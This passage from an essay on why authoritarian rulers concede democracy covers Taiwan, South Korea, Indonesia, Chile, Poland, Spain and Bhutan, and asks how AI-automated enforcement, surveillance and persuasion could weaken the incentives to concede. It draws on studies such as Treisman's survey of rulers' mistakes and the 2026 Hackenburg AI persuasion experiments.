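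In September 1986 opposition politicians founded the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) in defiance of the ban. President Chiang Ching-kuo could have arrested them, but he let the party stand, and within days he told the publisher of *The Washington Post* that he would end martial law. In the December election the DPP won more than a fifth of the vote and the KMT about two thirds. Chiang lifted martial law in July 1987 and died six months later.

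His successor, Lee Teng-hui, went much further. Students occupied a square in central Taipei in March 1990 to demand a new legislature, and that June the constitutional court ordered the members from the 1940s to retire by the end of 1991. Voters then elected a full National Assembly, which amended the constitution. They went on to elect a full legislature and finally the president.

| Election | KMT vote (percent) | DPP vote (percent) |
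|---|---|---|
| National Assembly, 1991 | 71 | 24 |
| Legislature, 1992 | 53 | 31 |
| Legislature, 1995 | 46 | 33 |
| President, 1996 | 54 | 21 |
| Legislature, 1998 | 46 | 30 |
| President, 2000 | 23 | 39 |

The KMT was right to expect to win free elections. It kept its majority in the legislature throughout and lost the presidency only in 2000, when a popular former member, James Soong, ran as an independent and took 37 percent of the vote. It won the presidency back in 2008.

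Conceding in stages gave the KMT another advantage, which the concession condition leaves out. The presidency, the biggest prize, came last, after the party had won three island-wide elections under the new rules. If the 1991 results had been terrible, the party could have stopped there, though that would have done it some harm. A ruler who is unsure of w can learn about it this way before risking everything. The case list in Treisman's *Online Appendix to “Democracy by mistake”* (2020) reflects this gradual pace by including Taiwan twice, in 1986–87 under only one of his eight definitions of democratization and in 1992 under all eight.

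### South Korea and Indonesia

South Korea's ruling Democratic Justice Party got 35 percent of the vote in the February 1985 legislative election, against 29 percent for an opposition party founded weeks earlier. Electoral rules that favoured the largest party preserved its majority. In June 1987 the president, General Chun Doo-hwan, had his party nominate another former general, Roh Tae-woo, to succeed him through an indirect election that Roh could hardly lose. Enormous protests followed. American officials warned Chun against using the army, and Seoul was due to host the Olympics the next year.

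On 29 June Roh promised a direct presidential election and an amnesty for the dissident Kim Dae-jung. Roh won in December with 37 percent. Kim Dae-jung got 27 percent and another opposition leader, Kim Young-sam, got 28, a clear majority between them. Roh's confidence that he would win must have been partly a bet that the two Kims would run against each other, and the amnesty made that more likely. Four months after the election, his party lost control of the legislature.

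Indonesia fits the theory least well. President Suharto resigned in May 1998 after the currency collapsed and riots killed more than a thousand people. His vice president, B. J. Habibie, took over and held free elections in June 1999. The ruling party, Golkar, had won 74 percent of the vote in the controlled election of 1997. This time it won 22 percent and came second, and Habibie lost the presidency that October.

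Slater and Wong admit that Indonesia is their most controversial case. They include it because Golkar used its nationwide organization to join every coalition government from 1999 to 2012, when they were writing. They conclude that a party may need less strength than the KMT had. But Golkar's reward looks more like a high S than a high w, because the party lost and was still quite comfortable afterwards.

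### Strength and pressure

Slater and Wong claim that the KMT conceded "precisely because there was no real threat to the party's political dominance" (quoted in Democracy Paradox's *The Democratization of Taiwan*). Gammon expects specialists on Taiwan and South Korea to object. Sustained protest in both countries left the rulers to choose between reform and a crackdown that might have caused worse unrest, so observers of the same events can ask, "did these regimes jump, or were they pushed?"

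Treisman reads all three cases differently from Slater and Wong. In *Democracy by mistake* he lists South Korea among the few transitions that probably fit the theory that elites concede to prevent a revolution. He presents Lee and Habibie as reformers whose parties had promoted them by mistake, and notes that angry KMT veterans expelled Lee after he left office. Slater and Wong can reply that their theory concerns the top leader's calculations and doesn't require most of the party to agree. Still, if the leader wanted democracy for its own sake, the party's good prospects only made it easier for him to bring it about.

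In the slow-decline column above, the party concedes only because it is both strong and under pressure. If the chance of overthrow were still 5 percent, holding on would be worth about 78 and the party would refuse. If the danger were as high as in the column but the party had only a 10 percent chance of winning, conceding would be worth 25 and it would also refuse. At that level of danger, it concedes only if it puts its chance of winning at 76 percent or more. Confidence makes the party willing to risk an election, but a warning prompts it to concede. In these three countries, the warnings came from voters, protesters, a financial crisis and the United States. No single cause explains any of the three cases, but pressure clearly mattered more in Seoul in 1987 than in Taipei in 1986.

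Michael Miller's *Shock to the System* (2021) covers 139 transitions to democracy since 1800. More than nine in ten took one of two routes. Some followed a violent shock, such as a coup, a civil war or defeat abroad, that had weakened the rulers. In others, an established ruling party democratized through elections and later regained power under democracy. Miller argues that in both cases the rulers had little to lose, either because they had already lost most of their power or because they expected to keep it.

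That finding supports the idea that rulers concede when they have little to lose by it. It is weaker evidence about the role of confidence, because Miller identifies the second route partly by how well the party did afterwards, which is not the same as how well it expected to do. The nine-in-ten figure also leaves out confident parties that never conceded.

Singapore's People's Action Party fell to 60 percent of the vote in 2011, and Slater and Wong thought it was then ideally placed to concede democracy. Instead it kept the controls that favour it, and its share recovered to 70 percent in 2015, slipped to 61 in 2020 and rose to about 66 in 2025. A ruling party may therefore be right for a long time to treat each bad result as temporary.

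Malaysia's ruling party, UMNO, wrongly expected to win. Slater and Wong argue that it reached its bittersweet spot in 1998, the same year as Golkar, but Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad chose to repress the reform movement. Gerrymandering then hid the party's decline until its coalition lost power in 2018.

### Warnings that would no longer matter

If the party in the table had the machine enforcers described in the first section, holding on would be worth about 95 in every column. The bittersweet spot would disappear, because the party's safety would no longer depend on its popularity. AI that was good at persuading voters could raise w, but conceding would still be worth at most 70. With human enforcers, a party in slow decline can see a steep decline coming and has to concede while it can still win, but with machine enforcers it could wait indefinitely.

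Controlled elections would still show the ruler that his support was falling, but he would use the results mainly to choose policies or replace an unpopular minister.

A recession would still reduce the income of a ruler with automated enforcement. Today's rulers also risk being unable to pay their soldiers and officials, who may then look for another employer. An automated state would not face that risk, but its machines need power and spare parts, so a deep enough slump could hurt it too.

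Protests by a broad mix of people frighten rulers partly because soldiers have relatives in some of the groups taking part. With fully automated enforcement, these protests would lose most of their force. A ruler might see a march of workers, students and shopkeepers as a chance to suppress three groups of opponents at once.

Foreign pressure would survive automated enforcement best because it doesn't depend on citizens' leverage. Taiwan's government needed American weapons against Beijing whatever its own people thought of it, and a state that relied on foreign chips to run its police would be similarly vulnerable. A ruler under such pressure would have more reason to hold free elections if he expected to win, since he could satisfy his foreign sponsor and stay in office. But the sponsor would have to want free elections enough to risk losing a client state.

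### Chile in 1988 and Poland in 1989

In October 1988 Chileans voted on whether General Augusto Pinochet, the only candidate on the ballot, should rule for another eight years. Treisman recounts that Pinochet was sure he would win. His advisers had watched the Philippine dictator Ferdinand Marcos disgrace himself with a fraudulent election in 1986 and decided that their best defence was to make fraud impossible.

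About 56 percent voted no. Pinochet demanded a state of emergency, but the other members of the junta blamed him for the crisis and refused. The opposition won a free presidential election in December 1989, while Pinochet negotiated protections for the armed forces.

Poland's Communists made a more complicated mistake. In April 1989 they agreed with Solidarity, the trade union movement they had banned, to hold a partly free election. The agreement reserved 65 percent of lower house seats for the Communists and their allies. Solidarity could compete for the rest and for all 100 seats in a new senate. According to Treisman, the Communists hoped that bringing Solidarity into parliament would win its support for painful price reforms.

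That June Solidarity won every lower-house seat it could contest and 99 of the 100 seats in the senate, which surprised even its own leaders. The Communists and their allies still had their reserved majority, but the Communists lost the government that August because two small parties that had followed them for forty years changed sides. With better polling, the Communists might have foreseen how people would vote, but not necessarily what their allies would do after a humiliating defeat.

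Pinochet and the Polish Communists misjudged the voters, but other members of the ruling group turned that mistake into a loss of power. A dictator who alone commanded an automated army could declare a state of emergency without asking the navy. In the first section's example, the incumbent with human enforcers would concede democracy if it put its chance of winning at 42 percent or more, so overconfidence could lead it to give up power unintentionally. With machine enforcers, it would not concede however high it estimated its chances. Automation would therefore make overconfidence much less dangerous to the ruler, even if he were no better informed.

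A ruler might also concede because he feared the machines were unreliable when they were perfectly obedient, and Treisman would call that a mistake too.

### How common the mistakes were

Treisman used more than 2,000 sources, including memoirs, diaries and diplomatic cables, to write a synopsis of each democratization since 1800. He then looked in each synopsis for ten kinds of mistake by rulers and rated his confidence in each judgment on a five-point scale. He counted an action as a mistake only if he could name a feasible alternative that would have improved the regime's chances of survival. The 74 percent of democratizations that he attributes at least partly to mistakes is an average, and the figure ranges from 67 to 85 percent depending on how one defines democratization.

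The table gives his average for each kind of mistake. The shares add up to more than 74 percent because many rulers made several. The last column is a guess about fully automated enforcement under one person's control.

| Mistake | Share of democratizations (percent) | If machines enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security services | 26 | Mostly impossible |
| Violence that provoked more opposition | 22 | Possible, but less dangerous |
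| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22 | Possible, but the ruler could ignore the result |
| A disastrous domestic policy | 18 | Possible, but less dangerous |
| A disastrous foreign policy | 17 | Still dangerous if it led to invasion |
| Alienating or dividing civilian elites | 15 | Less dangerous |
| Refusing a timely compromise | 13 | Less dangerous |
| Too little repression or surveillance | 12 | Rarer |
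| Concessions that got out of hand | 10 | Easier to reverse |
| Promoting a secret democrat or a weak leader | 8 | Still dangerous to the regime |

The share of democratizations that involved a mistake rose from 59 percent in the first wave, which Treisman ends in 1926, to 79 percent in the period since 1963. Early rulers' most common mistakes were foreign and domestic policy blunders and refusing to conciliate opponents at home. Later rulers more often alienated the army, used violence that backfired, or misjudged an election.

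Mistakes are easy to find in hindsight, since a ruler who has fallen could nearly always have done something better. Treisman anticipates part of this objection. Of the rulers who made any mistakes, about two thirds made at least two, so most of his classifications would stand even if a critic threw out one doubtful mistake per ruler. He also acknowledges a harder problem. He examined only cases in which democracy arrived, and dictators who stayed in power may have made mistakes just as often but been luckier.

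Even so, if three quarters of democratizations depended partly on rulers' bad decisions, as his count suggests, a technology that let rulers survive those decisions could prevent more democratizations than one that removed every good reason to concede. Most discussion of AI and democracy concerns whether rulers would still have good reasons.

### Whether better data would prevent the mistakes

While people still do the enforcing, a ruler's knowledge of public opinion matters a great deal. Dictators therefore commission confidential opinion polls and set up petition systems (Farrell 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*). They also need credible information to manage threats from elites (Talgatova 2026, *Information Control in Autocracies*). But people who fear punishment hide what they think, which economists call preference falsification.

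In Nicaragua in 1990, polls gave the Sandinista president, Daniel Ortega, such a large lead that he was writing his acceptance speech when voting ended. He lost by about 55 percent to 41. *Pens and Polls in Nicaragua* (1992) describes an experiment that Katherine Bischoping and Howard Schuman ran before the election. Their interviewers recorded answers with a pen that carried Sandinista colours, opposition colours or neither. Ortega led among people who saw the Sandinista pen or the neutral one. His opponent, Violeta Chamorro, led among those who saw the opposition's pen, which apparently reassured them that the interviewer was not working for the government.

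A larger poll would not have solved this. Suppose 15 percent of respondents say they oppose the ruler. If half of all opponents answer honestly, the true figure is 30 percent and he would win easily. If only a quarter do, it is 60 percent and he would lose. Polling a million people instead of a thousand would measure the 15 percent more precisely, but he still would not know what share of his opponents answer honestly.

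The political scientist Eddie Yang has found a similar problem in AI systems, which he called the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*. Developers train a censorship model on past posts to recognize politically sensitive wording. Where people have learned not to write dangerous things, the model has few examples. In a crisis people write them anyway, and the model has to classify language that was rare in its training data.

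Yang tested this with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. According to Farrell, Yang scored the posts with a real political sensitivity model from an unnamed Chinese social media company. Censorship was less accurate where there had been more repression, and this loss of accuracy was larger during crises. More data of the same kind hardly helped, but adding posts by Chinese-language Twitter users, who wrote without Chinese censorship, helped significantly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, cautions that foreign posts are only a partial substitute because the coded language people use on Weibo and WeChat may not resemble what they write on Western platforms.

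This is good evidence that repression damages the data a censor needs, but only indirect evidence about elections, because Yang measured how well a model recognized forbidden speech. A ruler deciding whether to hold a vote needs to know how many people hold an opinion, and a model could recognize every dissenting sentence on the internet without revealing how many silent readers agreed. The problem Yang found may also affect today's large language models less, since their developers train them on a great deal of uncensored text from the start.

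Rulers can also get around some preference falsification without AI. In a list experiment, researchers show half the respondents a list of, for example, three politicians and ask how many they support, but not which ones. The other half see the same list with the ruler added. The difference between the two groups' average answers gives the share who support the ruler, without any respondent having to say whether they do.

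*Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), by Timothy Frye and colleagues, used list experiments in Russia in early 2015 and estimated Vladimir Putin's support at about 80 percent, within 10 points of what people said when asked directly. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, found that over 90 percent of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 percent did in list experiments. Preference falsification therefore varies a lot between dictatorships, and a ruler can measure some of it.

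Such methods work only if people believe their answers are anonymous, which would be harder to believe in a state that advertised its ability to watch everyone. The state might learn more from behavior, such as people's searches, purchases and private messages, than from what they told a pollster, until they became careful about those too. Officials or engineers would still have to report the results to the ruler, and they might prefer to soften them.

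A ruler with better forecasts would still have to believe them. Several independent polls showed Pinochet losing before he lost. In an earlier version of his study, Treisman linked rulers' mistakes to overconfidence and the illusion of control, which more data would not necessarily correct. A precise-looking forecast might even make a ruler more overconfident.

Accurate information could sometimes help democracy. It would have warned Pinochet, but it might also have shown UMNO in 1998 that its support was eroding while there was still time to reform and win. Gammon makes the same point about China, where the party has repressed dissent so thoroughly that it no longer gets reliable signs that conceding reforms might make its own position safer. With excellent private data, the Chinese leadership might discover that it would win a free election, or that it would lose one. If the first section's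 comparison is roughly right, even a leadership that expected to win would concede only while it still had something to fear from refusing.

### The heir who wants elections

Choosing the wrong leader, one of Treisman's ten mistakes, could become more dangerous to a dictatorship if machines did the enforcing. In 7 to 12 percent of democratizations, depending on the definition, the ruling group had put someone in charge who turned out to prefer democracy or was too weak to resist it. General Franco believed he had ensured that Spain's dictatorship would survive his death. He chose Prince Juan Carlos as his successor and allowed the rise of Adolfo Suárez, whom he considered dangerously ambitious. Juan Carlos, as king, and Suárez, as his prime minister, dismantled the regime.

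Human enforcers can obstruct a reformer. In February 1981 Spanish officers stormed parliament to stop the transition, and King Juan Carlos had to persuade other commanders not to join them. Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 for similar reasons. An heir whose enforcement machines obeyed only him would face no such officers, so he could hold free elections more safely than Juan Carlos did. He would not need the usual incentives to concede, because he would prefer living in a democracy to ruling unchecked.

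A dictator who understood this would choose his successor carefully, perhaps using AI to search everything a candidate had written or said. But candidates would have a strong reason to hide their opinions, because the successor would inherit an army. The dictator might do better to instruct the machines never to permit a free election, and to make sure that no successor could change the instruction.

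## The wish to be seen as legitimate

Few heirs would rather live in a democracy than rule unchecked, but most rulers want people to accept their right to rule, and free elections are one way to win that acceptance. A ruler may want it because people who accept him are easier to govern, or because foreign governments reward elected leaders. He may also want it for its own sake, out of conviction, conscience or concern for how people will remember him. Automated enforcement would weaken the first of these reasons far more than the others.

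### Consent as a way to save on force

The French diplomat Talleyrand supposedly said that you can do anything with bayonets except sit on them. Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, cites the remark to explain why repression alone is too burdensome in the long run. He argues that autocracies rest on legitimation, repression and co-optation. Legitimation wins ordinary citizens' support, or at least their toleration, so that they don't rise up. Repression stops opponents from organizing. Co-optation ties generals, business leaders and other powerful people to the regime, often through patronage.

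People may support a regime for what it delivers, such as growth or order, or for what it stands for, such as a religion or an ideology. East Germany's rulers promised a utopia, then came under pressure in the 1970s to deliver a decent standard of living instead, and failed to do so. Citizens compared official claims with what they saw around them and became disenchanted, which Gerschewski considers the regime's weakness. He concedes that evidence for the importance of legitimation was still anecdotal when he wrote.

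A ruler can pursue either kind of support without elections. After 1989 China's Communist Party rebuilt its standing with economic growth, nationalism and ideology. The need for acceptance is therefore a reason to concede only when these other sources are running out, or when the ruler thinks an election would work better.

Some political scientists doubt that autocrats need popular support at all. Gerschewski replies that modern rulers and their subjects depend on each other too much for rule by force alone. He contrasts this with the "hydraulic society" described by the historian Karl Wittfogel, in which a despot controlled the irrigation water and could rule without limits. A ruler whose machines did both the policing and most of the work would be closer to Wittfogel's despot, controlling electricity and chips instead of water, and Gerschewski's reply would be much weaker.

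In the first section's example, consent that made repression unnecessary and overthrow impossible would be worth 59 to the ruler with human enforcers and 5 to the ruler with machines. (Both figures are generous, because popular consent doesn't stop coups.)

Force would still be a poor way to get some things, such as good ideas, which people rarely have on command. But people don't need a vote to have good ideas. Andrei Tupolev designed a successful bomber while he was a prisoner of the Soviet secret police, and Soviet scientists who had good housing but no say in government built the hydrogen bomb. AI that did research would make rulers less dependent even on scientists and engineers like these.

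Family life is harder to command. Romania banned most abortions in 1966, and births nearly doubled the next year, then fell back as people found ways around the law. Rulers also find it hard to compel honesty, as their trouble with opinion polls shows. People who trusted their ruler might tell him about poisoned water before it killed anyone. But he could get much of that benefit by protecting people who complain, and a ruler who was safe whatever happened would lose less by not knowing.

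These are reasons to treat people well and listen to them. They seldom amount to a reason to let people choose the government.

### Standing abroad

In 1962 Franco's government asked the European Economic Community for a path to membership, but got only a trade agreement eight years later. Spain applied again in July 1977, a month after its first free elections in four decades, and joined in 1986. Taiwan's rulers also hoped reform would improve their standing abroad.

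Like other foreign pressure, this incentive could remain after machines replace human police. But it only works if foreign governments can tell real elections from staged ones. Penjore writes in *Causes and Conditions of Bhutan's Democratic Transition* that "a democratic label is what any modern nation-state must wear on," and many autocrats have found the label sufficient without real elections.

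### Bhutan's elections without a demand for them

Bhutan, a Buddhist kingdom between India and China, is the best-known case of a ruler who introduced democracy when few of his subjects were asking for it. Jigme Singye Wangchuck, the fourth king, gave up power in stages. In *Democratization by decree*, Turner, Chuki and Tshering reviewed the usual explanations of democratic transitions and found most of them unconvincing for Bhutan.

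| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1981 | Committees in each district begin to plan local development |
| 1991 | Groups of villages get similar committees |
| 1998 | The king gives up executive power; the National Assembly elects the ministers and can vote on removing him |
| 2001 | He orders the drafting of a constitution |
| 2005 | He publishes the draft, tours the country to discuss it, and announces elections and his own abdication for 2008 |
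| 2006 | He abdicates two years early, at 51 |
| 2008 | Voters elect the National Assembly in March, and the constitution takes effect in July |

According to *The History of Institutional Change in the Kingdom of Bhutan* (Gallenkamp, 2011), in 1998 the king turned down explicit requests to keep his executive powers. He also restored parliament's right to hold a vote of confidence in him, which he had abolished in 1972, when he came to the throne as a teenager.

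His subjects were not enthusiastic. *Some Impact of Democratic Politics in Bhutan*, an article in a Bhutanese journal, describes "a huge opposition to the idea of democracy" and explains that people had more faith in the king than in untried parties. The election commission held two mock elections to show voters the process. Several districts had to postpone the first upper house election, in December 2007, because nobody was standing. In March 2008, 79 percent of registered voters turned out, and one party won 67 percent of the vote and 45 of the 47 seats. Turner's *Democracy Still Taking Root in Bhutan* describes democracy as a gift from the king that citizens could not refuse.

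Penjore, a researcher at an institute in the capital, reports the king's own explanation. The king said that the great weakness of monarchy is that a person becomes king by birth and not by merit, and that a country shouldn't depend on one person. He thought the best time to introduce democracy was when the country was peaceful, the economy was growing and relations with India were good. Most rulers consider elections only when something has gone wrong.

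National survival is another motive that would also fit these events. In 1975 India absorbed neighbouring Sikkim, another Buddhist monarchy, after decades of Nepali immigration had left the native population in the minority. Penjore lists Bhutan's sovereignty and security among the reasons for introducing democracy. However, Sikkim's prime minister had asked India to change the country's status, so a king who studied that case might have concluded that politicians were the danger. Gallenkamp believes that threats to sovereignty drove Bhutan's earlier reforms but finds no such threat behind those of 1998 to 2008, which he attributes to the king's vision.

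Events in Nepal were another warning to Bhutan's monarchy. A Maoist insurgency began there in 1996, mass protests forced King Gyanendra to give up absolute rule in April 2006, and an elected assembly abolished the monarchy in May 2008. The protests might explain why Bhutan's king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, abdicated earlier than he had planned, though this connection is only inferred from the dates. They came too late to explain why he gave up executive power in 1998, when the insurgency was still small.

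The treatment of the Lhotshampa, Bhutan's Nepali-speaking southerners, is a more serious reason to doubt that the king was selfless. His government tightened the citizenship laws in 1977 and 1985, imposed northern customs on the south, and held a census in 1988 to find illegal immigrants. Between 1989 and 1992, about 100,000 people fled or were evicted. The number who left under duress is disputed. *Countries at the Crossroads 2011* puts the number reportedly expelled by force at about 90,000. By comparison, Bhutan had about 318,000 registered voters in 2008.

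Few people were asking for democracy in 1998, partly because many of the southern protesters who had demanded political reform in 1990 were in refugee camps in Nepal. The remaining electorate was unlikely to threaten the throne. *Countries at the Crossroads 2011* describes both parties as dominated by royalist sympathizers. Penjore counts five former ministers among the eleven in the first elected cabinet. According to the Taipei Times (2008), the new king kept the power to make top appointments in consultation with others.

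The king may have sincerely wanted democracy for the people he counted as Bhutanese while excluding others from that group. Most of the evidence about what he thought comes from his own words and from admirers, so his actions are a better guide. He gave up real power that he could easily have kept, over the objections of people around him, and that is hard to explain without some conviction.

He also gave up less by conceding than most autocrats would have. A king doesn't stand for election, so for him conceding is worth S, the value of losing power safely. Suppose that keeping the throne in his family and his subjects' affection was worth 70 to him, and that he was as secure as the ruler with machine enforcers, for whom holding on is worth about 95. Then he would have conceded if living up to his principles was worth at least 25 to him. A dictator with no throne to keep, whose S is 20, would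 have to value living up to his principles at 75.

### Juan Carlos and the fate of other kings

When Franco died in November 1975, Juan Carlos inherited most of a dictator's powers. Within three years, Franco's heirs and the opposition had negotiated a constitution that left him with almost none of them, and he had accepted it. His defence of parliament against the coup attempt of February 1981 persuaded many Spaniards that he was a sincere democrat.

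He also had strong selfish reasons. His grandfather, Alfonso XIII, had accepted a military dictatorship in 1923 and lost his throne in 1931. His brother-in-law, King Constantine of Greece, swore in the colonels who seized power in 1967, tried to overthrow them that December and had to flee. In December 1974, less than a year before Franco died, Greeks voted in a free referendum not to restore him. A young king chosen by a dictator could conclude that the monarchy would survive only if he gave up its power. The conservative commanders he faced down in 1981 might also have had little need for him once they were in charge.

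Juan Carlos might have done the same things whether he cared only about principle or only about his crown, so we don't know what he would have done if his hold on power had been secure. With automated enforcement, a king in his position could ignore what had happened to Alfonso and Constantine, and his convictions would be his only remaining reason to concede democracy.

### How far anyone could rely on a ruler's convictions

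People who reach the top of a dictatorship have usually fought to get there, and their colleagues try to keep out anyone who might give power away. Hereditary succession screens out fewer such people, but few of today's autocrats are kings. Frederick VII of Denmark, Juan Carlos and Jigme Singye Wangchuck were all born into royal families, and all could give up power and keep a palace.

Cases as clear as Bhutan are rare. In Tonga, King George Tupou V agreed in 2008 to give up most of his powers, but rioters had burned much of the capital's centre less than two years earlier. Treisman counts secret democrats together with weak leaders whom ruling groups promoted by mistake, and he leaves out the many dictatorships that never democratized, so his count is only a rough guide.

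An invented example shows how much the selection of rulers matters. If each new ruler had a 5 percent chance of sincerely preferring democracy, and rulers lasted about 15 years, a country would have about seven rulers in a century and a 30 percent chance that at least one of them sincerely preferred democracy. If AI screening of candidates cut the chance for each ruler to 1 percent, the chance over a century would fall to about 7 percent. Medicine that kept dictators alive longer would lower it further, because fewer rulers would take power in a century.

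Security might also change what rulers want. Hegel argued in *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) that a master can't get the recognition he wants from a slave, because recognition counts only when it comes from someone free to withhold it. On this view, a ruler who already had wealth and safety might find that all he lacked was sincere approval, which he could get only by letting people refuse it. He could also afford to be generous, since an automated economy might leave him with far more than he could spend.

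History gives limited support to this hope. Many dictators seem to have been content with flattery, or unable to recognize it. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's dictator, looked astonished when a crowd he had summoned to cheer him began to boo. A ruler who did want honest approval could allow criticism and share his wealth without sharing power or letting people vote him out. He may also care less about his reputation if he expects to control what future generations read about him.

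Automated enforcement weakens the other motives but not conviction, which it would make safer to act on. Conviction could produce a concession where no other motive would, but nobody could count on it.

### Consent made by machines

AI might also let a ruler get people's approval, or something that looks like it, without giving them a choice. The best evidence on how persuasive AI has become is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

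| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours at the researchers' expense and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them.

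The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It produced about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people's views changed, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People were bad at noticing false claims from their partner.

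In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

The effects mostly wore off. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

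Loyalty to a ruler differs from an opinion on British policy. People can judge a ruler partly from experience, since they know what they earn and whether the police have arrested a cousin. East Germans had heard the official claims for decades. The participants had also volunteered, and they could disagree without risk. A citizen who knew the state was running the chatbot might agree with everything it wrote and believe none of it, and the ruler would have trouble telling whether the agreement was sincere.

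A ruler would have some advantages that the researchers did not. He could make people talk to the system every week, although nobody has shown that repeated conversations add up. He could also silence everyone who disagreed with it, so people would hear fewer arguments that might change their minds back. His files on each citizen might help less than he expected. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reviews research on AI persuasion, reports conflicting results on whether tailoring messages to the person makes them more persuasive. It also describes experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI persuaded voters, mainly with relevant facts and evidence. These voters lived in democracies, where a candidate's supporters can at least point to a record that others are free to dispute.

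A ruler may not need to change anyone's mind to keep order. People hesitate to rebel when they think their neighbours support the government, and thousands of automated accounts posing as citizens and praising it online could give that impression. This would work less well on people who knew how common such accounts were, but the fakes could still make real opponents hard to find.

Persuasive AI could make some rulers more willing to hold elections by improving their chances of winning. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever controls the most capable systems could gain influence. If only the ruler's party had them, the opposition could have little chance of being heard, even with secret ballots and an honest count. A ruler who wanted sincere consent would have to let his critics use equally capable systems, or he couldn't tell how much of the agreement he had earned.

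## Insurance against losing power

Every ruler eventually loses power, if only by dying, and many worry about what will happen to them or their families afterwards. A ruler with this worry may accept courts, elections and other limits on his power because the same limits will apply to his successor, who will then be less able to mistreat him or his family.

Under the first section's values, and leaving aside the cost of repression, a politician who expects to hold power with probability p gets 150p − 50 without limits (100 for ruling, −50 for an overthrow) and 50p + 20 with them (70 for governing, 20 for losing safely). He does better with limits whenever p is below 0.7, so they are slightly better for him even if he has a two-in-three chance of staying in power.

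Mexico may be an example of such insurance. The Institutional Revolutionary Party had held the presidency for 65 years when Ernesto Zedillo took office in December 1994. Within weeks he pushed through a reform that let a third of the members of either house of congress ask the Supreme Court to strike down a new law. The party controlled both houses, so it did not need this power at the time. It lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000, and could then use the court to challenge its successors' laws. But Zedillo had other reasons to reform a discredited court system, so the sequence only suggests insurance.

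### What a ruler can insure

Outgoing rulers have used many legal devices to protect themselves. Most of those in the table come from *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (Albertus and Menaldo 2018), a book about how dictatorships shape the democracies that follow them.

| What the ruler wants to keep | Ways to protect it |
|---|---|
| Life and liberty | Amnesties, bans on retroactive punishment, friendly judges, separate military courts |
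| Property | Constitutional guarantees of ownership |
| A political future | Favourable electoral rules, appointed seats in parliament, bans on hostile parties |
| The guarantees themselves | Large majorities for amendments, a second chamber, federalism |

Chile's dictatorship used nearly all of them. Before Augusto Pinochet handed over the presidency in 1990, his government gave every electoral district two seats. The leading list of candidates took both only if it won more than twice as many votes as the runner-up, so the right could get half the seats with little more than a third of the vote. In the senate, Pinochet's opponents won 22 of the 38 elected seats, but nine appointed senators left them without a majority. Pinochet remained head of the army until 1998.

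Pinochet's insurance didn't protect him abroad, because Chile's constitution couldn't bind foreign courts. In October 1998 British police arrested him in London on a Spanish warrant, and he spent more than 16 months in custody there. He died in 2006 without having been convicted.

Enforcers want insurance too, especially if they have tortured or killed people. South Africa's 1993 transitional constitution protected soldiers, police and civil servants from replacement by the new government. A ruler with automated enforcers would have fewer accomplices to protect, but also fewer allies with their own reasons to defend an amnesty.

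Rich people outside the government may want protection from the dictator. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Gaming Democracy*, point out that autocrats sometimes seize the property of the rich, who have no reliable courts to turn to. The rich may therefore prefer democracy if they can first put obstacles to redistribution in its constitution. A ruler whose machines did the work would need the rich less, so they would have more reason to want courts but less power to get them.

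### Constitutions written before leaving

Albertus and Menaldo's book covers 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them (66 percent), the new democracy inherited a constitution that the old regime had drafted and adopted. Twenty-six of those 80 democracies later annulled the inherited constitution.

The share of transitions with inherited constitutions depends on how one counts transitions. Fearon and Francois, in *Elite-Initiated Democratization*, used the same constitutional data with a different list of regimes and found 37 inherited constitutions in 77 transitions between 1946 and 2004, or 48 percent. Albertus and Menaldo's definition of democracy also requires power to pass between parties at some point, which leaves South Africa, one of their main examples, out of their data.

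An inherited constitution isn't always insurance. The 80 cases include Romania, where the communist constitution did not protect Nicolae Ceaușescu, whom soldiers shot in December 1989. Some of the other countries may have kept the old constitution only until they had time to write a new one.

To measure the effect on redistribution, Albertus and Menaldo compared policy changes in countries that became democratic under an inherited constitution with those in other new democracies. Under inherited constitutions, total government spending was lower by about 1.8 percent of national income, social spending by 0.5 percent, and revenue from taxes on income, profits and capital gains by 0.6 percent. These annual differences are modest, but they add up over decades.

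Albertus and Menaldo also claim, on weaker evidence, that outgoing elites do at least as well under such a democracy as they did under dictatorship. In their simplest comparison, government spending was lower than under dictatorship by 0.9 percent of national income. After they allowed for the type of preceding dictatorship, it was higher by 3.4 percent, and the differences in social spending and taxation were too uncertain to interpret. The elites may have done better than they would have under a new constitution, but worse than they did under dictatorship.

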